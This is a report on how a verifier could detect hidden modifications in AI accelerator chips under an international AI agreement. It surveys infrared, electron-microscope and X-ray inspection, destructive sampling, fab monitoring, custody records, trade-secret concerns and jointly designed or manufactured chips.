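Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent to infrared at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors still respond weakly to light in that range. Many chips, including accelerators, sit face down on their boards with bare silicon on top, so a camera can image the circuits through the back of the chip.

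Huang removed the infrared filter from a consumer camera, lit the backs of several chips with 1,070 nm lamps, and photographed the light reflected by the lowest layers of metal. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than with visible light, so each exposure takes several seconds. The chip stays soldered to its board and still works afterwards. Each pixel in his pictures covered between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). On a processor made in a 55 nm process, he could make out the memory blocks, the input and output circuits and the texture of the logic areas, but not individual logic gates.

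An image of an 800 mm² die, about the size of one of the two in an Nvidia B300, would contain roughly 630 million pixels at the finest of these resolutions. A 24-megapixel camera would need 26 photographs to capture it, with a few minutes of exposure in total. A verifier could therefore photograph every accelerator in a data centre if technicians removed the coolers.

The photographs would reveal a large addition, such as an extra block of memory or a second processor, but would probably miss a small one. At the density of TSMC's N3P process, each pixel would cover nearly 290 transistors, so the 400-transistor trigger would take up less than two pixels.

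Huang proposes combining the photographs with a self-test that is hard to fake. The test's answer would depend on data the chip has accumulated in normal operation, and a cheating circuit would need extra transistors for every bit of that data. The designer could add bits until any circuit able to fake the answer was large enough to show up in a photograph. By his rough estimate, a 28 nm chip would need only a few bits, and finer processes would need more. The method would require a chip designed for it, preferably with an open design, and he recommends it more for small security chips than for everything in a system.

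Infrared imaging may also fail on chips made with the newest processes, because TSMC's A16 and Intel's 18A both put the power wiring on the back of the chip, between the camera and the transistors, and infrared light does not pass through metal. Leaving the back exposed also conflicts with protecting the chip against later tampering. Flashbots notes that the usual coatings and protective meshes would cover the surface that the camera has to image.

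### Taking a chip apart under an electron microscope

A scanning electron microscope can resolve details of a few nanometres, but only on a surface. To see a whole chip, technicians open the package, photograph the top layer of wiring, etch or polish it away, and repeat down to the transistors, which destroys the chip. Software joins the pictures of each layer and traces the connections between layers. The microscope's field of view is so small that one chip may need tens of thousands of pictures, according to the journal Engineering.

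The best public test of how well this finds modifications is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four real chips made in successively finer processes. A "red team" introduced ten small mismatches between each chip and its layout file, at random places. The mismatches were in standard cells, the small ready-made groups of transistors from which designers assemble logic. In some places the chip had a logic cell where the file showed only filler, and in others it had a different cell from the one in the file. The 40 changes affected about 0.001 percent of 3.4 million cells.

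The "blue team" had to find them. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back to expose the lowest layer, photographed that layer, and aligned the pictures with the layout file. Software then searched for logic where the file had filler, and compared each remaining cell with a model picture of its type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
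| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |
| Computing time | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the 28 nm chip. This is encouraging for a small chip on an older node. On the 65 nm chip, the team found every change in about a day, with six false alarms for a person to check. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms across the four chips, so cleaner preparation would reduce them.

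The misses could have come from blurry pictures or from cells that look alike. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, says that machine learning could probably find the changes they had missed. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) used a better method to compare the same pictures and found all of the planted changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But it also found that some cells with different functions look alike in these pictures, most often at 28 nm, so better microscopes alone may not be enough. A designer who expects inspection can leave such cells out, which favours chips designed for verification over those already on the market.

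The experiment was easier than a real inspection in other ways. The red team chose its changes at random, whereas a saboteur would choose changes that are hard to see. The blue team also had the true layout file. It examined only the lowest layer, so it could not have noticed a change in the wiring above. Some modifications leave the layout unchanged, so comparing shapes cannot find them.

Scaling up to an accelerator would mostly take more time and money. At the speed achieved on the 28 nm chip, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, for an 800 mm² die. A hundred microscopes splitting the die could finish in under two weeks. At the same false-alarm rate, there would be about 300,000 false alarms, which would take one person about 830 hours to check at ten seconds each.

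These figures cover one layer, imaged just sharply enough for 28 nm cells. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels, and an accelerator has at least a dozen more layers. Some layers also cost more to image than others. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* reports that good images of the contacts between the transistors and the wiring cost 16 times as much as images of a wiring layer. A wealthy state could probably still examine a few accelerators thoroughly, but it could not use them afterwards.

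### X-ray images of an intact chip

X-rays pass through the whole chip, so in principle they can show every layer without removing any. Hospital CT scanners work this way, combining views from many angles into a three-dimensional image. However, no existing lens can focus X-rays finely enough to show a modern transistor.

Ptychography avoids this by not using a lens. The chip moves in tiny steps through a narrow X-ray beam, and a detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each step. Neighbouring positions overlap, so each part of the chip contributes to several patterns. An algorithm then works out which structure would produce all of them. Repeating the scan at different angles gives the third dimension. The beam's waves have to be in step with one another, and producing enough such X-rays usually takes a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that sends electrons round a ring. Engineering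 counted more than a dozen suitable machines worldwide.

In 2017 a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged a chip with X-rays at a resolution of about 15 nm, but had to carve a small pillar out of the chip first. Two years later it avoided the carving by tilting the chip in the beam, though it still polished the silicon on the back down to 20 micrometres. In *Chip Scan*, Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2020) report scan times for a chip made in a 16 nm process. A coarse scan of a square 300 micrometres wide, at a resolution of 500 nm, took 30 hours. A fine scan of a circle 40 micrometres across, at 19 nm, took another 60 hours. They also put a false wiring pattern into a small part of the layout file, and their software automatically found the mismatch with the X-ray image.

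In 2024 the team reached a resolution of 4 nm on a commercial chip. It had found that a slight wobble in the beam was blurring the images, and it removed most of the blur by taking many very short exposures at each point and grouping those with the beam in the same position. But the sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, and the researchers had cut it out of the chip with an ion beam, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours.

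Each of these scans covered only a tiny part of the chip. The next table shows how long one instrument, running continuously, would take to scan an 800 mm² die at the same speeds.

| Method | Resolution | Area covered | Time | Time for 800 mm² | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared photographs | 1–2 micrometres | whole chip | seconds per picture | minutes | yes |
| Electron microscope, lowest layer only | enough for most 28 nm cells | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 3.4 years | no |
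| X-rays, 2019, coarse | 500 nm | 0.09 mm² | 30 hours | 30 years | thinned but not cut |
| X-rays, 2019, fine | 19 nm | 0.0013 mm² | 60 hours | 4,400 years | thinned but not cut |
| X-rays, 2024 | 4 nm | at most 0.00002 mm² | 40 hours | 190,000 years | no |

In the 4 nm row, for example, each scan covers a circle 5 micrometres across, an area of about 20 square micrometres. The die has an area of 800 million square micrometres, so scanning all of it would take about 41 million scans of 40 hours each, not counting the time spent moving and preparing samples.

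Stronger X-ray sources will speed up imaging. According to Physics Today, an upgrade to the Swiss synchrotron could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, but the whole die would still take some 4,700 years. Holler and colleagues hoped that better sources and optics would together supply 10,000 times as many usable X-rays. They projected that the instrument could then image a square millimetre at 50 nm resolution in less than 30 hours. At that rate the whole die would take up to 2.7 years, and the images would be too coarse because the finest metal lines in the 2 nm generation repeat every 20 nm, according to Flashbots. The 2019 instrument also accepts chips of only up to 1.2 by 1.2 cm, while an 800 mm² die is about 2.8 cm wide.

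High-resolution X-ray methods are still too slow to inspect microchips on a large scale, according to *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025). The researchers plan to use the flat, regular layering of chips to reduce the data they need to collect, which should also expose the chip to less of the radiation that damages it. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) describes a laboratory instrument that resolves chip features of 160 nm without a synchrotron. Imaging the same region with an earlier detector had taken about 240 hours. An inspectorate could own such an instrument, but it would show only the coarser wiring in the chip's upper layers.

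These results support Harack and colleagues' judgement that nobody can yet image a whole leading-edge chip without destroying it. X-rays can resolve single transistors in a sample, and Holler and colleagues saw no fundamental barrier to a resolution below 2 nm. The obstacle is speed, because scanning a whole die at 4 nm resolution in a week would require an instrument about ten million times faster than the one used in 2024. Even with such an instrument, somebody would have to show that an AI chip still works after that dose of X-rays.

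### Destroying some chips to judge the rest

The thorough methods ruin the chip, so a verifier can apply them only to a sample. If a fraction f of a large batch is altered and the examination never misses an alteration, the verifier will find no altered chips in a random sample of n with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

A verifier that tests 300 chips and finds none altered can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the batch are altered. If 1 percent were altered, 300 tests would find none of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. More generally, if n tests find no altered chips, the altered share is below about 3/n with the same confidence. To show that fewer than about one chip in 10,000 is altered, the verifier would have to test and destroy 30,000 chips.

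The size of the sample matters much more than the size of the batch, which is why opinion polls work. But a poll does not try to find one particular voter. In a batch of 100,000 chips, the chance that 300 tests find anything depends on how many chips are altered:

| Altered chips among 100,000 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered chip among 100,000, the verifier would have to destroy 95,000 of them. Sampling therefore works well only when cheating requires many altered chips. Harack and colleagues give an example of cheating that requires just one device, which lets an outsider into a protected group of AI chips, where it could read large amounts of unencrypted data.

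Examinations also miss some alterations. If each one detects an existing alteration with probability d, the chance that all n examinations find nothing rises to (1 − fd)ⁿ. With 1 percent of chips altered and 300 tests, a detection rate of 37 in 40, the average in the experiment by Puschner and colleagues, raises that chance from 5 to 6 percent. A rate of one half, as with the replaced cells at 28 nm, raises it to 22 percent. A verifier who saved time by examining a random tenth of each die would miss a small alteration nine times out of ten, which would raise the chance to 74 percent. If the method cannot detect the alteration at all, d is zero and testing more chips does not help.

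The cost would not necessarily rule this out. At about $40,000 each, 300 B300 chips cost $12 million. Imaging the lowest layer of one die from each would take about 1,000 microscope-years at the 28 nm speed. Flashbots puts the price of an advanced microscope at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the thousand needed to finish in about a year would cost hundreds of millions. The batch of 100,000 chips costs $4 billion, so a verifier might accept that expense if the treaty mattered enough. Examining all the layers at the resolution a 3 nm chip requires would cost many times more.

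### Drawing the sample and proving a finding

The formula holds only if the sample is random. A maker who knows which chips the verifier will take can make sure those are clean. Flashbots sketches a procedure to prevent this. The seller enters every chip in a public register. A public source of random numbers then determines which chips go to which examiners, and some go to a second examiner as a check on the first. Buyers also get their chips at random, so a maker cannot send an altered one to a chosen customer.

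Flashbots designed this procedure for examinations that leave the chip working. If an examiner destroys a chip and reports an alteration that the maker denies, the pictures could be of another chip, and the original is no longer available to check. Chips are identified by secret keys stored in their circuits, so a partly dissolved chip can no longer be identified this way. This would matter a great deal between rival states, since one might welcome an excuse to accuse the other.

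*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, offers several partial remedies. Examiners could stop halfway and keep the remains, or makers could mark the silicon so that fragments remain identifiable. The organisers could add deliberately altered chips to catch examiners who do not look properly. The most practical suggestion in the notes is to do the work in public, as in some election recounts. For two states, this would mean a joint laboratory where both sides watch the chip from the rack to the microscope. The workshop did not produce a complete protocol, and a joint laboratory would show the maker's design to the people the maker wants to keep it from.

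### Why a clean chip says little about the next one

A fab prints every wafer in a production run with the same masks. If somebody has altered a mask, every die printed with it has the alteration, so a verifier's small sample will probably include an altered die. A maker who wanted only a few altered chips would need a separate mask and run. This would be expensive and conspicuous for a company, but a government might consider it cheap.

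A 300 mm wafer holds about 60 complete dies of 800 mm². If one wafer's worth of altered dies ended up in a batch of 100,000 chips, testing 300 chips would give a 16 percent chance of finding one. A verifier would need access to production, not just to finished chips, to look for the extra mask or the unexplained wafer.

No two chips are identical, so a verifier can't examine one exhaustively and then show that the others match it exactly. Lines vary in width, materials vary in composition, and transistors switch at slightly different voltages. Engineers even use these differences to identify individual chips. A circuit called a physical unclonable function turns the differences into a key that, according to Flashbots, no fab is precise enough to reproduce. Holler and colleagues note that finished wiring can also deviate considerably from the shapes in the layout file, so they checked whether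 the right points were connected rather than whether every edge was in the right place.

Any comparison needs a tolerance, because one that is too strict would fail every unaltered chip. But a tolerance loose enough to pass unaltered chips may also pass chips with small alterations. As Harack and colleagues warn, a sample that passes therefore does not guarantee that the remaining chips are unaltered.

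A verifier's best option with present methods is to combine them. It could photograph every chip in infrared, take apart a random few, and use the photographs of those found clean as a reference for the rest. If the photograph of an intact chip matched the reference, that chip could have no large addition in its lowest layers. On a 3 nm accelerator, the photographs could still miss a change to a few hundred transistors. Someone would also have to guard the chips after inspection to keep them from being swapped.

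## Monitoring manufacture without exposing the maker's secrets

A verifier with access to the fab could track every mask and wafer and see each layer before the next one covers it. Ilhan and colleagues make the fullest case for building trust during manufacture in existing fabs. They trace possible attacks from design through manufacturing and review the known countermeasures. They propose combining several of these, with the strictest checks on the chips and production steps where a successful attack would do the most harm. Neutral third parties would do the checking, and companies would share production data by methods that keep its contents private. They want the scheme to work even between geopolitical competitors.

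### Counting chips and knowing what is in them

Most treaty proposals require less of fab monitoring. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests on-site inspections to determine how many chips a fab makes and what kind, possibly with inspectors always present. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) adapts measures from nuclear inspections. Fabs would report their stocks of advanced chips and chip-making machines, and inspectors might watch the gates for both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) expects that fabs would need monitoring and that an international body would keep a register of powerful AI chips.

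A count reveals only the fab's output and perhaps its yield, the share of dies that work. Competitors would like those figures but could not use them to make a better transistor.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats establishing what each chip contains as a separate job. It rates physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible within a year. It adds that if an agreement relies on functions built into the chips, inspectors may also have to evaluate the designs and compare a few randomly selected chips with them, perhaps many times during development. Inspectors might easily notice that a fab had left out an entire agreed mechanism, but noticing 400 extra transistors is much harder. The rest of this section is about that harder task.

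### What the US military learned from fab data

The US Department of Defense, now the Department of War, has a milder version of the problem because it needs advanced chips from commercial fabs it does not control. Its older approach, Trusted Foundry, relies on people, with accredited suppliers making the chips under government oversight and security-cleared staff doing any classified work. A newer approach, Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance, relies on data instead. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) presents the findings of a 27-member panel that compared the two at the request of Congress.

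Small variations ruin chips, so fabs already measure almost everything they do. In the newer method, an outside analyst searches these records for signs of tampering. An unexplained delay may have given somebody time to alter a lot (a group of wafers that move through the fab together). Unusual settings may mean that the fab treated one customer's lot differently, and surplus wafers may mean that it made extra copies.

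A pilot programme tried this on three military designs, two made on Intel's 16 process and one on GlobalFoundries' 12LP. Both foundries handed over the data. They already collected nearly everything the government asked for, apart from the country of origin. But the formats varied, the volume was daunting, and reviewers found it very difficult to cross-check different kinds of records by hand. The pilot also covered only the lowest of three levels of assurance and left out packaging.

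Coleman's panel rated how likely it was that an adversary could alter a custom military chip at each stage, given the defences available in 2023:

| Stage | Likelihood of alteration | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Design | high | high |
| Design verification | medium | medium to high |
| Mask making | low | medium to low |
| Wafer fabrication | low | medium to low |
| Packaging | high | high |
| Testing of finished chips | high | high |
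| Configuration and programming | high | high |

The panel concluded that extra security for masks and wafers should not be a priority, because an adversary would find it extremely difficult to change either without detection. This seems right for an infiltrator, who has to get past the fab's staff and instruments. In a treaty between rivals, though, the adversary may be the fab's own operator, who controls both. The low ratings for masks and wafers therefore do not apply to a treaty, though the high ratings for the other stages probably do.

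### From layout file to masks

Dorschel and colleagues write that once the layout file is finished, a designer has to trust that it reaches the foundry unaltered, that nobody tampers with the masks or wafers on the way, and that the fab follows the layout and process steps exactly. A verifier who follows a lot of wafers through the fab can check some of this at each step.

Before production, the designer and the verifier commit to a hash of the approved layout file. If the file that arrives at the foundry has the same hash, nobody changed it in transit. The masks are harder to check because the foundry adjusts the layout's shapes to compensate for how light blurs them. The verifier would have to repeat that adjustment with the foundry's own software and settings, then compare the result with photographs of every mask. Inspecting masks is efficient because one mask prints its layer on every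 die in the run and is still usable after inspection.

A match shows that the declared masks agree with the approved layout. The layout may still contain a hidden modification, perhaps one its designer doesn't know about. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026) used an open-source design process to show how compromised design software can affect design files and later stages. The fab might also keep a second, undeclared set of masks.

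This check exposes more secrets than any other because whoever performs it handles the complete chip design and the foundry's rules for adjusting shapes, which contain much of what the foundry has learned about printing small features.

### Logs of tools and recipes

Each machine in a modern fab records which lot it processed, when, and with what recipe, meaning settings such as temperature, gas flow and duration. The fab could send the verifier a hash of each entry as soon as the machine makes it, which would prevent anyone from rewriting the log later. The recipe could stay secret. The fab would commit to it once, and the verifier would check that every lot ran under the same commitment. The fab would have to mix a secret random number into the hash, or a rival could try likely settings until one matched.

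The verifier could also use cameras and seals on the mask store to check that only inspected masks reached the lithography machines. This would detect the use of an undeclared second set of masks, as long as the cameras covered every route to the machines.

A recipe can be the same for every lot and still be harmful. The University of Arizona (2025) describes simulations of an experimental type of memory for AI accelerators, in which a shift of less than 5 percent in the thickness of an oxide layer could cause hidden errors in the stored data without any change to the layout. Accelerators in service do not use this memory, but the example shows why the verifier may need to know the recipe itself, which the hash conceals.

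A hash also doesn't show that an entry is true, since a dishonest fab could log the approved recipe and run another. To catch this, the verifier would need its own instruments on the production line. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* includes such instruments among its measures for fabs. It also considers inspecting the chip-making machines directly, but warns that this could be technically harder, disrupt production and raise stronger concerns about secrecy. The verifier's instruments would raise secrecy concerns too, because an instrument good enough to catch a false temperature reading would also record the true temperature.

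### Taking wafers out midway

The verifier can check the logs against the wafers. A random draw selects a wafer and a moment during production, and the fab hands over that wafer unfinished. The examiner can then photograph the newest layer without first stripping away later layers.

Fabs usually move wafers in lots of up to 25. At 60 complete dies per wafer, an order for 100,000 large dies takes about 1,670 wafers, or 67 lots. Withdrawing one wafer from each lot removes 4 percent of production. If the maker has altered one wafer in each of ten lots, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 percent. With one altered wafer in each of fifty lots, the chance is 87 percent. But a wafer withdrawn before the step at which it would be altered shows no sign of it. If half the draws come too early, the chances fall to 18 and 64 percent.

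If the maker has altered only one wafer in the order, the verifier has at most a 4 percent chance of drawing it. Destroying 300 finished chips, as in the earlier example, destroys far fewer dies and gives a 16 percent chance, because the chips come from nearly 300 different wafers. Withdrawing whole wafers is therefore a poor way to find a rare alteration. The verifier would do better to photograph a small, randomly chosen part of every wafer and return the wafer to the line, as fabs do for their own quality control. The verifier's microscope would then have to be inside the fab's clean room.

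Either way, the examiner sees details that no competitor can learn by buying the finished chip. Fabs shape a chip's permanent layers using temporary ones that they later remove, so only an unfinished wafer shows how the fab shaped the permanent layers.

### Custody after the fab

Finished wafers leave the fab for cutting, packaging and testing, often at other companies. A custody record links these stages. Each party signs an entry for what it receives and what it passes on, and each entry includes a hash of the previous one so nobody can remove a step unnoticed. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes using signatures and hashes to link the design files, the manufacturing data and the finished silicon, along with independent review.

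The record has to refer to the actual chip, which can be identified by small physical differences between chips. A tester can measure a die's physical unclonable function while the die is still on the wafer, and a verifier can measure it again in the data centre. If the two measurements match, it is the same die. This would catch a swapped chip, but not a genuine die packaged next to a compromised one, so every die in an accelerator's package, including the memory, would need its own history. Keys and low-level software loaded at the end need checking too.

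Custody records reveal a chipmaker's customers, quantities and yields, which are less sensitive than its manufacturing recipes. Companies already sell such records. For example, FedTech's *How Government Can Assure Supply Chain Integrity and Speed Innovation Process* (2026) describes an Intel service that offers a verifiable chain of custody through a limited set of countries. Several consortia have defined how to combine permanent chip identities with outside certificate authorities, but Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* calls the implementation "spotty, at best."

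### The trade-secret objection

The main objection to monitoring chip manufacture is that it would expose trade secrets. The leading companies owe their advantage to their process recipes and chip designs, and monitoring thorough enough to rule out hidden modifications would reveal both. The companies, and the governments that benefit from their lead, will therefore refuse.

Recipes and designs explain part of the lead, but machines matter too. A TSMC recipe written for an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine would be of limited use to SMIC, which cannot buy one. Rivals can also learn a good deal about a design by taking a finished chip apart, although this doesn't show them how to make the chip reliably. A foundry that loses most of its large dies to defects would find that knowledge very valuable, so the premise is strongest for recipes and the experience behind them.

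How much monitoring reveals depends on what the verifier wants to establish and who inspects. A count reveals little, but comparing masks with the layout requires a person or machine to handle the entire design. In an account published by SEMI, a speaker from the chip designer Qualcomm named leaks of design secrets as a top threat and listed insiders, poorly secured suppliers and weak controls on subcontractors among the causes. Each inspector with access to the design would add to that risk.

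The prediction that companies will refuse to share their secrets is the hardest to dismiss, although they do share them when they gain from it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that foundries see a great deal of the designs they manufacture and give designers a kit of information about their own process in return. In the American pilot, two foundries, Intel and GlobalFoundries, gave production data to a government, but that government was a friendly customer and neither process was at the leading edge. Even so, Coleman's panel called the sharing of proprietary data "a major barrier" that might prevent the method from growing beyond the pilot. Some makers of design software would not let anyone see their tools' output without a confidentiality agreement. In an earlier programme for military satellite-navigation chips, licensing disputes left critical blocks out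 of the design files, so the government could not fully rebuild and verify the design it was paying for.

A rival state would start from a much worse position. US export controls exist partly to keep advanced chipmaking out of China's hands, and Chinese inspectors in a leading-edge fab would work against that aim. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the report by Harack and colleagues, says that, in general, a verification scheme may be reasonable for data such as road traffic patterns but impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Governments could compel their companies to cooperate, but would do so only if they wanted the treaty more than they feared a leak. There is no direct evidence of how TSMC or Nvidia would respond to a serious offer with strong protections.

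### Letting somebody else look

Ilhan and colleagues propose a neutral authority that would see the maker's secrets and pass on only its conclusions. Coleman's panel reports that independent assessors have worked alongside Trusted Foundry suppliers for many years, so fabs can operate with outsiders inside them, but those assessors serve the maker's own country. An authority between rivals would need staff whom neither side suspected of working for the other, and the verifier would have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

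Nuclear inspectors have tried to solve a similar problem with an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and displays only "pass" or "fail". In a fab, this could be a sealed computer that receives the layout file, the foundry's adjustment software and the photographs of a mask, and lights a green or red lamp. A single pass or fail result per mask would reveal almost nothing about the design. Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. But a fab would need only a few of these computers, and they could be slow, so engineers could build them from chips made on an older node.

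Cryptography could also protect the logs. The two sides would first agree on a rule, for example that every lot must use the approved masks and that no lot may wait more than six hours between certain steps. The fab would then commit to its logs and produce a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the committed logs satisfy the rule. The verifier could check the proof without seeing the logs or learning anything else about them. Producing the proof takes far more computing than checking the logs directly, and it doesn't show that the logs are accurate, so the verifier still needs trustworthy sensors or random draws. *BlindMarket* (2026) addresses the related problem of selling design blocks that a buyer can verify while their contents stay confidential.

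### How much assurance for which chip

Companies would have less to lose if the deepest monitoring applied to only a few products. The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* already sorts custom military chips this way, setting three levels of assurance based on how much a failure or subversion of the whole system would hurt the country and how critical the chip is to that system. In August 2026 the agency published its first-level practices for custom chips and a catalogue of threats in 18 categories, as IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reported. The practices mainly cover packages with a single die, according to the chip company Rambus, so they would need to be extended to cover AI accelerators.

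In an AI agreement, the chips in a network tap would belong in the top tier because they are inside the trust boundary. They could also be made on an older process with fewer secrets to protect. Tiers help much less if the agreement relies on the accelerator's own reports, because the accelerator would then need the strictest monitoring, and it comes from the fabs with the most valuable secrets.

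Ilhan and colleagues hope to make trust in hardware "measurable rather than assumed." Coleman's panel had concluded that nobody can measure assurance, only judge it from evidence, and considered the word "quantifiable" in the programme's name a mistake. A verifier can still calculate the chance of drawing an altered wafer, but not the chance that the maker has found a way to cheat that nobody else has thought of. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, found that no formal process yet existed for ensuring trustworthy hardware across the whole supply chain.

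*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues for a lower standard, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections, under which tampering should leave evidence even if it can't be made impossible. Fab monitoring comes closer to meeting this standard. To alter a few wafers, a dishonest fab would have to make a mask in secret, get it past the cameras, falsify the logs, escape the random draws and keep its staff quiet, and any of these steps could fail. A government in full control of the fab might still succeed, particularly if it had prepared the building before the inspectors arrived.

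By late 2026, practical experience covers the simpler safeguards and only within one country or among its partners:

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Independent assessors working with a fab | in use for US military chips |
| Signed custody records | on sale, unevenly adopted |
| Tiers of assurance | in use for some US military chips; first level for custom chips published in 2026 |
| Fab data for outside security review | piloted on three US designs |
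| Confidential verification of design blocks | research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs about fab logs | proposed |
| Neutral authority accepted by rival states | proposed |

Ansari estimates that the mechanisms treaties need most would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, about as long as manufacturing may remain concentrated enough for them to work. Monitoring also can't cover chips made before it starts. The millions of accelerators that Nvidia is making in 2026 will all leave the fab without any of these checks by a rival state.

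## Designing and making chips jointly

When a verifier monitors a fab, one state makes the chips and its rival watches. In a joint project, both states would take part in making them, and the verifier would depend less on evidence from the maker. The states could share as little as a design document or as much as a whole factory.

### Reviewing an open design

At a minimum, the two sides could share an open design. Their engineers would read the same specification and code and agree on a layout file, and one side would have the chip made. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG proposal, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider starting from existing security chips, but expect most commercial ones to fall short. Manufacturers build these chips to resist attackers weaker than a rival state, rush them to market and tie them closely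 to other proprietary circuits. Aarne and Petrie find open projects more promising, such as OpenTitan, a design for a complete security chip, and Caliptra, a security block for data-centre chips.

Reviewers can read every line of an open design and still miss a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers that many cryptographers suspect the NSA deliberately weakened. The algorithm uses two published constants, and anyone who knows a certain mathematical relation between them can predict its output. Whoever chose the constants could have picked them so as to know this relation, and nobody can tell from the constants whether that happened. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that the parties design the most sensitive parts together from scratch and justify each choice to one another. For example, the parties could derive such constants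 from random numbers that both contributed.

A joint review makes it hard to hide anything in the design, but it doesn't show what the fab made. No one has tried it on a whole leading-edge accelerator either. Caliptra occupies only a tiny part of the chips that include it, and no company has published the full layout of an accelerator made on the newest manufacturing process.

### Making separate copies

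Each side could instead make the agreed chip in its own fab. Neither would have to trust the other's factory, but each would trust only the chips it made itself. Apple did something similar in 2015, when it had both Samsung and TSMC make its A9 phone processor on their newest processes at the time. Samsung's version measured 96 mm² and TSMC's about 105 mm², because each foundry has its own rules for drawing transistors and wires. Two states could likewise share a logical design but not a layout file. They couldn't both make a chip at today's leading edge, though, because SMIC has no equivalent of TSMC's newest processes.

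Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two copies of a security processor, one from each side, into the same device. Every message would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one copy would then be useless unless the other copy had the same one. Third countries could also trust the device, as long as they believed the two blocs were not working together. The second copy might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 percent to 10 percent of the cost of the AI chip, which Aarne and Petrie think is tolerable. The circuit that compares the outputs would still need protection that both sides trust, perhaps several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. Either side could also disable the device at will by making its own copy produce a different output.

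### Splitting one chip between two fabs

In split manufacturing, an advanced fab that the designer distrusts makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted fab with an older process then adds the upper layers, whose wires are wider and easier to print. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) credits the idea to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and places a typical split between the third and fourth metal layers. The advanced fab sees millions of logic gates but not all the connections between them, so it has trouble working out which gates to tamper with.

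However, a foundry can often guess the connections it isn't shown, because design software puts connected gates close together to keep the wires short. A gate with a missing connection therefore probably connects to one of its neighbours. Perez and Pagliarini (2020) warn in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* that splitting alone may not give enough security, and review the defences that researchers have added to it.

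Split manufacturing works by keeping the design secret from the advanced fab, which would be difficult in an agreement between rivals. If both states have reviewed the design, the fab's government already knows where every wire goes. One side could choose the upper wiring in secret, but then the other would have no reason to trust the chip.

Most research in this area assumes that the design's owner is honest, but in a joint project neither side would accept the other in that role. Sisejkovic and colleagues, for instance, treat the owner as the trusted party and look for attacks by everyone else. Their "cooperative scenario" is listed among the attack models, after those for each company in the supply chain, so it seems to mean attackers working together, not states sharing production.

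Split manufacturing also doesn't fit the way foundries work. Researchers have shown that it is feasible, but *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021) points out that foundries don't normally deliver unfinished wafers and that no clear framework exists for the cooperation it needs. A variant avoids these problems by dividing the system into two complete chips. *Securing Digital Systems via Split-Chip Obfuscation* (2020) puts the security-critical parts on a trusted chip made with an older process, and the parts that need speed on an untrusted, advanced chip. The advanced fab therefore can't alter the security-critical circuits. But *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (2019) notes that only a fraction of a design fits on the older chip, and that the older chip tends to determine the speed and power use of the whole system. The approach is only useful when the trusted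 fab lacks the newest process, because otherwise that fab could make the whole system.

### Sharing a production line or a fab

On a jointly staffed line, engineers from both states would run the machines, load the masks and approve each change of recipe. Anyone who wanted to alter a wafer secretly would have to deceive or recruit colleagues from the other state. Monitoring already risks exposing the fab's trade secrets, and joint staffing would expose more of them. The engineers would also still have to trust machines whose internal workings few of them understood, in a building that one state may have prepared before the other's staff arrived.

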